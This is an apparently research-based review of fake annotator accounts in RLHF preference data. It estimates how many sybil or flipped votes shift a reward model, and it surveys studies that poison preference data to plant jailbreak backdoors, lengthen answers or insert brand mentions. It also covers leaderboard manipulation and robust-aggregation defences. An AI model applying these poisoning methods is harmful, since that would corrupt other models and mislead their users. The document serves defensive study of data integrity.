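# Fake annotators in RLHF preference data: detecting and removing sybil votes versus robust aggregation

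## What is a sybil vote, and how does it reach the model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's choices. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model until it produces answers with high scores. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers rely on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for what people value in an answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

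Each recorded choice is a vote, and whoever casts it is an annotator, paid or not. The training procedure treats votes as if they came from separate people, so someone who runs twenty accounts gets twenty votes, and could use them to make a model favour a product or take safety less seriously. When one party runs several accounts that the developer counts as different people, those are sybil accounts, and their votes are sybil votes. A developer can try to find these accounts and discard their votes, or can combine all the votes by a rule that limits the influence of any small group. Few experiments have tried either defence on preference data, so much of the evidence comes from work on public rankings of models, crowdsourcing, and federated learning, in which many parties train one model without sharing their data.

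### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them by a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune its language model GPT-3. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise votes, so one contractor's ranking of nine answers entered the data as 36 votes. For most comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement.

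The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a number r. The link between these numbers and the votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Put the other way round, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first answer. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded votes are most likely, which means minimising the sum, over all votes, of

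$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{winner}}) - r(x, y_{\text{loser}})\big)$$

Each vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to one minus the probability that the model already gave to that outcome. A vote for an outcome the model rated very likely therefore hardly changes the scores, while a vote against a settled consensus has almost the maximum effect. The formula includes the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the annotator.

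In the last stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, for proximal policy optimisation) trains the language model to raise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model under training gives answer y, and π with the subscript SFT is the same probability before this stage began. The second term is a penalty on drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Developers can then gather new votes on the new model's answers and go round again. Each such round or batch is a collection phase; Lambert mentions 14 of them in the data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

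Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method known as direct preference optimisation, but the votes still decide the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the whole procedure as an unintended election. It reviews a proof that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a crowd with mixed preferences amounts to a Borda count, in which an option's score is its average rank across the voters. A known weakness of this rule is that annotators who understand it can gain by misreporting their preferences.

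### Twenty accounts against a hundred people

Suppose 100 honest annotators compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 60 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of A. If 20 sybil accounts then vote for B, the count becomes 60 to 60 and the gap falls to ln(1) = 0. With one more sybil vote, the count is 60 to 61 and the reward model scores B higher.

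The attacker needed one sixth of all votes to reach the tie. In general, if a share p of honest annotators prefers A, the attacker reaches a tie with a sybil share of (2p − 1)/2p. This share grows as honest annotators agree more. It is 9% of all votes when they split 55 to 45, and 44% when they split 90 to 10. An attacker who can change existing votes instead of adding new ones needs only half as many, or ten in this example, because each change takes a vote from A and gives it to B. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of attacker, who might bribe hired annotators or hijack their devices.

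The optimisation stage can enlarge the effect. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective above, each answer's probability would equal its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a common factor. If β = 0.1 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, a model trained on only the honest votes would produce A about 58 times as often as B (1.5 to the tenth power), giving A a 98% share of the two. With twenty sybil votes in the data, A's share would fall to 50%. The sybil votes would therefore lower A's share by ten points in the poll and by 48 points in the model's output. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

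The example is also artificial because a pair of answers rarely collects 100 votes. In InstructGPT's data, most pairs collected one. The reward model is a neural network that generalises from pair to pair, so a vote about one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers. Sybil votes therefore do not have to outnumber honest votes on any particular pair, and Wu and colleagues succeeded in some experiments with far less than a sixth of the votes.

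### How one party gets many accounts

Douceur described the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, where computers rely on many strangers' machines so that no single bad one can do much harm. He distinguished an entity, the actual machine or person, from an identity, the label by which others know it. In a sybil attack, one entity forges several identities. His main result is that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, a newcomer can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large system meets.

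A network might demand proof of effort, such as the solution to a computational puzzle, before it accepts an identity. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still hold ten identities. If the network checks newcomers one after another instead of all at once, the number has no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each identity. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help either, because once enough fakes are inside, they can vouch for the rest.

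Douceur points out that if each bad entity can run g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, a voting rule that withstands 20% bad accounts withstands only 2% bad people if each of them can open ten accounts.

A developer of language models is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it can act as the central authority or hire one. How far it does so depends on how it collects votes. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Wu and colleagues also list crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where requesters post small paid tasks to anyone who has signed up. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public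 site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Developers also collect votes through their products. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side, and many services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Developers use some of these votes for training and others only to compare models.

What a second account costs on each route, and what traces it leaves, is here a matter of inference from how the routes work.

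| Route | Cost of a second account | What the collector can record |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted staff | High: a second hiring, contract and payee | The vendor: account, time, device and payment. The developer: whatever the vendor passes on |
| Crowd platforms | Moderate: a second sign-up and usually a second payment account | The platform: all four. The customer: often just a worker number and times |
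| Public comparison sites | Low: where no login is needed, a fresh browser session may do | Session, time and some device or network traces; no payment |
| Buttons in products | Low for free accounts, a subscription fee for paid ones | Account, time and device; payment for subscribers only |

On the paid routes, a second account earns wages, so some people will open one for the money, with no wish to influence the model. Nobody has that motive on the free routes, but almost nothing stops people who have other motives. The company that collects the data and has the most complete records may also not be the one that trains the model. Lambert reports that data vendors have failed to deliver what they contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action, which is a reason not to take a vendor's checks on trust.

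### Four explanations for the same votes

Twenty extra votes on the pair above could come from several kinds of people, and the arithmetic separates some of them.

Careless annotators click more or less at random. Twenty of them split about evenly, bringing the count to 70 against 50 and reducing the gap from 0.41 to 0.34. On average, they shrink the gap but never reverse it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state the general condition in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*: errors that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as the data grow, but a persistent bias in one direction does not. Careless work can also add such a bias, for example when someone always picks the longer answer to save time.

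One dishonest annotator with one account moves the count to 60 against 41, a gap of 0.38. The amount of work one person can do under one name limits the damage, but that limit is higher when the workforce is small. If 40 contractors share the work evenly, each casts 2.5% of the votes, and where most comparisons get a single judgement, there is usually no other vote to offset a dishonest one.

Twenty sybil accounts bring the gap to zero, and so do twenty honest people who prefer B. The vote counts are the same in both cases, but with the sybil accounts the reward model has learned what one party wants, while with the honest voters it has learned that opinion is evenly divided. A developer should delete the sybil votes, or at most count them as one, and keep all the honest ones. But the developer can't tell who controls the accounts from the votes on a single pair.

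Longer voting histories make fake annotators easier to detect, but honest annotators disagree often enough to hide many fake votes. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on votes from four fifths of their annotators, and these models correctly predicted 69.6% of the remaining fifth's votes. Honest annotators therefore contradicted the models on about three votes in ten. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned votes, because any suspicious vote may reflect an honest but unusual preference.

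Agreement among accounts is also weak evidence that one person controls them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators who work under the same strain for the same vendor may shift their judgements in the same direction, but they have not measured this. Shared instructions or a shared culture could have the same effect, and the studies they review find patterns in annotators' disagreement that follow belief and background.

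### What pooling erases

Any method that might tell these cases apart depends on knowing which votes came from the same account, and many datasets do not record this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the RLHF datasets open to analysis usually include the prompt, the answers and the vote, often a timestamp, and annotator IDs only unreliably. The Bradley-Terry loss does not use IDs, so a pipeline can run without them.

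Once the votes are pooled, a developer can no longer tell which account cast each one. A count of 60 to 60 could come from 120 separate people, or from 100 people and one operator who cast 20 votes. The developer can't check whether the twenty late votes for B came from accounts that also agreed on every other prompt, or compute an anomaly score, which measures how unlikely an account's votes would be if it belonged to an ordinary annotator. If the developer learns in March that an account was fake, they can't remove its January votes. They can still give individual surprising votes less weight, but people with minority views cast surprising votes too.

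Account labels also make it possible to limit how much any one account contributes. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user ID, but did not apply such a limit to votes. This kind of cap restricts a single heavy user, but someone with ten accounts could still contribute 2,000 prompts, because a label doesn't show who owns the account.

Defences against sybil votes act either before the developer combines the votes or during that step. Filtering removes suspect accounts or votes beforehand, and can use anomaly scores, the timing of votes across collection phases, and identity checks at sign-up or later. It can wrongly discard an honest annotator's votes, and any sybil account it misses keeps its full weight. Robust aggregation keeps all the votes but combines them in a way that limits how far a limited share of bad ones can move the result. It doesn't require judging individual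 annotators, but its guarantees hold only while the sybil share stays below some threshold, which an attacker with enough cheap accounts can exceed. In a federated-learning test in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), a defence that used the median size of participants' updates as its reference failed once fifteen sybils had joined, because the median update then came from a sybil.

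## How much harm can fake annotators do, and do they exist?

Researchers have measured the harm by corrupting public preference datasets and training models on the result. Bad votes making up 0.5% to 5% of the data often changed the reward model and sometimes changed the language model trained with it. The researchers altered votes directly instead of using real sybil accounts, and none of them documents a case in which one party ran many annotator accounts to manipulate a model. Their results show what a given share of bad votes can do, but provide much less evidence about how many fake annotators it would take to cast them or how many exist.

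### Corrupting the reward model and the language model

Early work found that reward models were easy to corrupt and that language models were harder. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They altered votes in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A reward model trained on clean data scored the safe answer above the harmful one in about 75% of test pairs. Corrupting 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut this to 44% on prompts with the trigger, which is worse than guessing. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data corrupted, so a developer's ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

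An attacker had to poison about 5% of the preference data to get the backdoor into the finished language model. The reward model scores the answers in the last stage of training, so the attacker can't mislabel them directly. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer would reuse the attacker's prompts in that stage.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, showed that an attack can work by changing only votes, without a trigger. Their method, RankPoison, reverses selected votes so that the model learns to write longer answers, which cost customers more because providers charge by length. They reversed 5% of the votes in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 pairs, and used it to train LLaMA-7B. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments), and the corrupted model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts. The reward model's accuracy at picking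 the safer answer fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 5% of votes at random, choosing only from pairs where a reversal would favour the longer answer. The model then wrote longer answers on 57% of prompts, compared with 73% under RankPoison. The share of harmful answers was 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison and 7.4% for the clean model. Careful selection therefore made the attack both stronger and harder to notice. However, it required access to the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues describe as a worst case, and it did no better than random choice when only 1% of votes were corrupted. As a simple defence, they discarded the 5% of examples that the reward model fitted worst. This reduced the share of prompts with longer answers from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

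### How the effect varies with the model and the share

These experiments covered only a few models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models in eight scenarios, using direct preference optimisation. In four scenarios, the attacker corrupted 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset to make the model mention a company, a politician or a political topic whenever a trigger appeared. Averaged over these four, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer, since they were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family and less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

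Each of the other four scenarios corrupted 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, to make answers worse in one respect. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on the benchmark's scale, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

Only the second group of scenarios resembles what annotators could do. In the first group, Fu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the winning answers to include the chosen name, and someone who can only pick between two answers can't do that. Those results fit a dishonest data supplier better than fake annotators.

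Fu and colleagues also varied the corrupted share r from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency f with which the name appeared rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, the fit was

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

This gives a frequency of 0.06% with no corruption, 0.25% when r is 1%, and 4.5% when r is 3%. Each extra percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation therefore suggests that the smallest shares have little effect, because a very low frequency multiplied by four is still very low, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model. The straight-line fit also fails at high frequencies. For the same model and the name Trump, it gives a frequency above 100% when r is 3%.

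rDPO, a training rule designed for mislabelled data, did little to help. On Llama 2 7B, the average attack success was 28.6 with rDPO and 30.0 with the ordinary method.

### What later work changed

The 2024 experiments corrupted preference data and mostly left the rest of training alone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) also corrupted the sample answers that developers use to fine-tune a model before collecting votes. They tested Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, again using a backdoor and the HH-RLHF dataset.

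On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, corrupting only the reward model's data had no meaningful effect on the finished model, even at 5%. With direct preference optimisation, corrupting 2% was enough for the attack to succeed every time. Corrupting only the sample answers failed, because clean preference training afterwards suppressed the backdoor almost completely. Combining the two methods required less corrupted data. With direct preference optimisation, corrupting 0.5% of the 4,500 sample refusals, or about 22 examples, and no more than 1% of the votes brought the success rate close to 100%. The combination also succeeded with a separate reward model, where neither method had worked alone.

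This makes the earlier 5% figure less certain. Rando and Tramèr also included corrupted data in the fine-tuning stage for simplicity, though they report that their attack works without it. The two teams used different models and measured harm differently, so the disagreement is unresolved. The disagreement matters for sybil accounts because the same people may supply both fine-tuning and preference data, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

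Other recent work asks how few votes an attacker needs in principle. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse direct preference optimisation for a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. They prove that reversing one vote changes the training gradient (the push that the data exert on the weights) by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. The effects of several reversals therefore simply add up. To make training settle on weights of the attacker's choosing, the reversals must cancel the push g that the clean data exert at those weights. One reversal contributes at most 2β, where β again sets the penalty on drifting from the starting model, so

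$$\text{number of reversed votes} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

When the target is further from what honest votes support, g is usually larger and the attacker needs more votes. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. These depend on how much individual votes shift the result and how many shift it in the same direction.

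Their tests on real data, from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, were small, with 7 of 50 votes reversed in one and 10 of 401 in another. They built each test so that a successful attack existed, then checked whether their methods could find it. The results support the theory for this simplified model, but they don't show that ten votes could redirect a commercial chatbot. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), a related theoretical paper, shows how an attacker who has a working set of reversals may be able to get the same reward function with fewer. The shares of votes reversed in the older experiments are therefore not minimums.

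Yang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who can only add preference pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) likewise contrasts large sets of added pairs with small sets of chosen reversals. Sybil accounts can add votes or, in effect, reverse them. On a public site, their votes are added to everyone else's. In a paid project where each pair gets one judgement, a fake annotator takes a pair that an honest annotator would have judged, so a dishonest vote works as a reversal.

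### How few votes can change a ranking

Public rankings of language models offer a simpler test, because they use the Bradley-Terry model to give each language model a single score. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, ICML 2026) estimates how much each vote supports the current order, then changes the most influential votes first and recalculates the ranking. The table shows how many changes it took to put a different model in first place, with changes limited to 5% of all votes.

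| Dataset | Votes | Votes dropped | Votes reversed | Votes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena questions, judged by language models | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | No change within the limit |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | No change within the limit |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | No change within the limit |

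The smallest numbers probably reflect near-ties at the top, where a small change can swap two models. They matter less once uncertainty is taken into account. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap, it took 13 times as many changes on average. The overall order was harder to change than first place. After thirty well-chosen reversals in the Chatbot Arena sample, the new ranking still had a correlation of about 0.985 with the old one, where 1 means an identical order. Thirty random changes hardly affected the ranking.

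In other simulations, too, a small share of targeted votes changed the rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) changed the leader by removing two votes, and Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, moved models up two or three places with under 2% of votes. These counts can't be carried over to RLHF, because a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, while a ranking of 64 models has only 64 scores to shift. Two near-equal models can also swap places with little change in either score.

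### Why the experiments leave out the accounts

Almost all of this work treats votes as separate items, without grouping them by who cast them. Rando and Tramèr describe their attacker as a malicious annotator, but they simulated one by altering mostly random conversations in an existing dataset, because recruiting annotators and generating new answers would have cost too much. Fu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted examples at random, while Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues selected them by their effect. The lack of reliable annotator IDs in most public datasets encourages this approach.

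The number of accounts needed to corrupt a given share of the votes therefore depends on the size of the workforce. If 40 contractors divide the work evenly, two of them cast 5% of the votes. On a platform with 10,000 equally active accounts, it takes 500 accounts to cast that share. An attack that needs 5% of the votes could therefore be easy to carry out among the contractors but conspicuous on the platform.

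Sybil accounts would also need to cast a larger share of the votes than the share corrupted in the experiments, where every altered vote contradicts the original. An operator who always votes for the longer answer will often agree with honest annotators, and those votes change nothing. If the two agree half the time, the operator must cast 10% of the votes to reverse 5%. Honest-looking votes cast as cover would raise that share further.

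A paid annotator also usually has to judge whatever pairs the platform assigns, whereas RankPoison searches the whole dataset for the most useful ones. An operator with many accounts sees more pairs and can be more selective, so the real effect probably lies between that of random choice and that of ideal choice. Annotators who write their own prompts, as in HH-RLHF, have more freedom. No experiment described here measures these trade-offs or tests whether a developer could spot the accounts from their combined histories.

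### What counts as a documented case

Proving a sybil attack on preference data requires showing that one party controlled several accounts and that those accounts voted. Payment records, shared devices or an admission could show common control. The experiments do not establish either point. Rando and Tramèr call it "reasonable to assume" that an adversary could control some fraction of the data, given how much of it developers need and how hard it is to curate. Fleisig and colleagues simulated manipulation on more than 100,000 public votes and did not report finding anyone who had manipulated them.

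Fleisig and colleagues cite criticism of Arena's rankings that its rules on testing before release gave some companies more data than others, though the extent of this is disputed. This complaint is about how Arena treats companies and does not involve fake voters.

Low-effort annotation is probably more common in preference data than deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists annotation errors and limited expertise among the causes of random noise, which can occur without an attacker. The tests with thirty random changes are little evidence that widespread carelessness is harmless, because thirty votes were only 0.05% of that dataset.

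An annotator who secretly asks a language model which answer to choose may be a real person with one account, but the developer gets the model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. If many annotators rely on the same model, their votes will resemble one another much as sybil votes would, even though nobody coordinates them, so this practice is easy to confuse with sybil voting.

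When an annotator account is traded, one person has signed up for it and another casts its votes. Someone who buys one account commits identity fraud but gains only one annotator's influence, while someone who buys ten becomes a sybil operator. An advertisement for accounts would therefore be evidence of a market, but it would not show who bought them or whether the buyer wanted wages or influence.

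Platforms and data vendors hold most of the records that could show how often this happens, and they have a commercial reason not to disclose fraud in data they have sold. The lack of a proven case in the research literature is therefore weak evidence that sybil annotators are rare.

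## What can robust aggregation guarantee, and where does it fail?

A robust aggregation rule limits how far sybils can move its result. The limit depends on the share of sybils and disappears when that share reaches the rule's breakdown point. A plain average has a breakdown point of zero, because a single account can move it any distance by reporting a large enough score. Most of the evidence is theorems from statistics and voting theory. The few experiments on preference data corrupted individual votes without considering which accounts cast them.

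### A median over accounts

A developer who knows which account cast each vote can fit a separate set of scores to each account's votes and then combine the sets. The median rule gives each answer the middle of its scores across accounts. Federated learning uses the same rule on participants' model updates.

Let e be the sybil share. To push a score down as far as possible, the attacker gives every sybil account a score below all the honest ones. The sybils then fill the lowest e of the order. The median lies at 0.5, so a share 0.5 − e of all accounts, all of them honest, lies between the sybils and the median. Honest accounts make up 1 − e of the total, so the median lands on the honest quantile

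$$q = \frac{0.5 - e}{1 - e}$$

With 20 sybils among 120 accounts, e is one sixth and q is 0.4. If the sybils all score below the honest annotators, the median becomes the score of the honest annotator at the 40th percentile instead of the 50th, and if they all score above, it becomes the score at the 60th. Exaggeration doesn't help the attacker, because a sybil score of −5,000 moves the median no further than any other score below the honest ones.

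How much a percentile shift matters depends on how widely honest annotators disagree. If their scores follow a bell curve, the largest possible shifts are as follows.

| Sybil share of accounts | Honest percentile reached | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47th | 0.07 |
| 17% (20 of 120) | 40th | 0.25 |
| 33% | 25th | 0.67 |
| 45% | 9th | 1.34 |
| 50% | None | No limit |

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the scores at each end and averages the rest. If the developer drops 20 of the 120 scores at each end, this removes all the sybil scores at the bottom but also the 20 highest honest scores. The average of the remaining 80 is 0.35 standard deviations too low, slightly worse than the median. This trimmed mean also breaks down once the attacker has 21 accounts. Its advantage over the median is that it uses more of the data when nobody attacks.

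On a single choice between two answers, the median gives no more protection than a majority vote. Each account's input is either A or B, and the middle input is whichever answer more than half the accounts chose. Twenty-one sybils would therefore overturn a 60-to-40 honest majority.

The median limits the influence of accounts that cast many votes. Suppose 100 honest annotators cast 50 votes each and five sybil accounts cast 1,000 each. The sybils would then hold half the votes in a pooled dataset. The median counts each account once, so the sybils are only five of 105 and can shift the result only from the honest annotators' 50th percentile to between their 47th and 48th. An attacker can respond by spreading the same votes over more accounts, so the strength of this protection depends on how much each additional account costs.

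A second benefit comes from scoring features that many answers share, such as length or politeness, instead of scoring each answer separately. A sybil vote may be the only vote on its pair, but if every account has a score for politeness, the sybil's score is one among many. This works only if the accounts have judged enough of the same things, because when only one account has judged an item, the median is that account's score. A regularised median, like the one in the scoring system Solidago, reduces this problem by pulling scores based on few accounts towards a neutral value.

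However, the same sybils can vote at full strength on every question. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three proposed changes and 60 honest voters. Each honest voter wants only one change, and each change has 20 honest supporters. An attacker adds 21 sybils who vote for all three. Each change then passes by 41 votes to 40, although every honest voter opposes two of them.

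### Many features and filter algorithms

Taking a median separately for each feature becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. Twenty sybils among 120 accounts can shift each feature's median by 0.25 standard deviations. If the features vary independently, the combined shift is 0.25 times the square root of the number of features, or 5 standard deviations for 400 features. A reward model that adds up many features can therefore be badly wrong even though each median has moved only a little.

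Researchers in high-dimensional robust statistics have found rules that avoid this growth. The best known are the filter algorithms that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016. They work because a group of accounts can't shift the average far without also increasing the variance. If sybils make up a share e of the accounts and sit at distance D from the honest average, they move the overall average by eD and add e(1 − e)D² to the variance in that direction. With a sybil share of one sixth and a distance of three standard deviations, the average moves by half a standard deviation and the variance roughly doubles, from 1 to 2.1.

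A filter algorithm finds the direction in which the accounts' scores vary most. If the variance is higher than honest accounts should produce, the algorithm removes or down-weights the accounts furthest out in that direction and checks again. It stops when no direction has suspicious variance. Any remaining sybils can then shift the average only slightly, regardless of the number of features.

Filter algorithms combine the two defences, since they reach a robust result by removing accounts. Their guarantee depends on knowing roughly how honest accounts vary. Honest annotators who share an unusual view can increase the variance in one direction, as fake accounts do, so the algorithm may remove them. A developer also needs many more accounts than features to measure the variance reliably, so a filter over 400 features would not work with 40 contractors.

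### Losses that tolerate wrong votes

Many preference datasets have no reliable account labels, so researchers cannot take a median over accounts or filter accounts. Some have instead changed the training loss so that a few wrong votes do less damage, whoever cast them.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M. It gives each vote i its own correction δᵢ, which stands for an annotator's error or bias on that vote. Training chooses the scores and the corrections together to minimise the sum, over all votes, of

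$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{\text{winner}}) - r(x_i, y_{\text{loser}}) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The penalty λ keeps most corrections at zero. If the reward model already scores the recorded winner well above the loser, the vote needs no correction. If it does not, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - \big(r(x_i, y_{\text{winner}}) - r(x_i, y_{\text{loser}})\big),\; 0\Big\}$$

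Putting this value back into the loss shows that the method caps each vote's push on the scores at λ. If λ is 0.1, a vote the model gave a 2% chance has a push of 0.1, compared with 0.98 in ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the error for a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and answers. If s of the n votes are corrupt and no correction exceeds a fixed size, the squared error in the scores is at most a constant times

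$$\frac{s + \text{number of prompt-answer combinations}}{n}$$

The error disappears as the dataset grows, provided that the number of corrupt votes grows more slowly than the total. This condition fails when someone controls a fixed share of the annotators. If 5% of votes are always corrupt, collecting more data doesn't lower that share. The theorem also uses a penalty so high that the best value for every correction is zero, which makes R3M the same as ordinary training. It therefore doesn't show what the corrections add, and the evidence for them comes only from the experiments.

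In those experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and on a dataset of Reddit summaries, without corrupting the votes. They had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the trained models' answers with those of a model that had received no preference training. The table shows how often each method's answers won.

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 59.9% | 57.7% |
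| R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Filtering: train once, drop the pairs with low score gaps, train again | 55.1% | 62.6% |

Each test used 800 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the gains over ordinary training are suggestive, but the half-point difference between R3M and filtering on summaries could easily be chance. Filtering required twice as much training. R3M adjusted 1.2% of the dialogue votes and 10.8% of the summary votes, and Claude agreed with these votes less often than with the rest. Some of the adjusted votes may be unusual opinions rather than mistakes.

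A test with simulated robots resembled an attack more closely because it reversed the votes with the clearest right answers. For a running robot, reversing about 6% of votes did little damage with either ordinary training or R3M. When 25% were reversed, R3M helped, but performance still fell to 21% of the normal level, compared with 9% under ordinary training.

R3M can also make a model more sensitive to a narrow majority. When 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, ordinary training gives A a 60% chance of winning. With λ at 0.1, R3M gives A 93%, because it treats most of the dissenting votes as errors. If 21 sybils then vote for B, ordinary training gives B about 50%, while R3M gives it about 90%. These figures apply to one pair that the model can score freely, whereas real reward models generalise across pairs. Still, a method designed for occasional mistakes may fail against a bloc of accounts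 that vote together, because once the bloc's side has a majority on some kind of question, R3M treats the honest votes against it as errors.

### Removing the votes that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* presents a newer method that protects against deliberately chosen reversals. It builds on Yang and colleagues' finding that, in their simplified model, reversing a vote changes the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of this change depends on how much the two answers' features differ and is the same whether or not the recorded vote is honest. A developer can therefore calculate the possible damage from each vote before training, without knowing which votes an attacker has reversed.

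Trim-K ranks the votes by the damage each could do and removes the top K. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them at reduced weight. In the main experiment, the most dangerous vote kept 9% of its normal weight, and votes further down the ranking kept more. Neither version identifies the attacked votes, so both discard or weaken many honest ones.

The guarantee requires K to be at least as large as the number of reversed votes. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the possible damage from each vote, in descending order, and N for the total number of votes. The gradient then differs from that of ordinary training on clean data by at most

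$$\frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction limits the effect of losing honest votes, and the second limits the effect of any reversed votes that remain. This formula alone doesn't show that trimming helps, because without any defence, K reversals can change the gradient by at most the sum of the K largest values divided by N, which is less than the first fraction. A tighter version of the guarantee replaces the first fraction with the actual effect of the lost votes, which may be much smaller. The paper does not present its theorems as a ranking of the methods.

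In the main experiment, the researchers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 votes in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They used KL divergence, which is zero when there is no difference, to measure how far each model's answer probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean votes. When the attack reversed the most damaging votes, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary training, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K.

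The benefit was much smaller when the attacker chose votes to steer the model towards a particular target. In this case, the researchers added a penalty that kept every model near its starting point. The distance was 0.130 with this penalty alone and 0.118 with Trim-K added, a reduction of 9%. Trimming works best when the attacker picks the votes that the defence removes, but an adaptive attacker has a reason to pick others.

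The paper describes a 30% reversal rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. In further tests on three datasets, the penalised versions beat ordinary training when 20% to 30% of votes were reversed. At lower rates, the defence could do more harm than the attack, so a developer who expects sybils to cast 2% of the votes might do better without it. K is also hard to choose, because setting it too low voids the guarantee and setting it too high discards more honest data.

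### When annotators vote strategically

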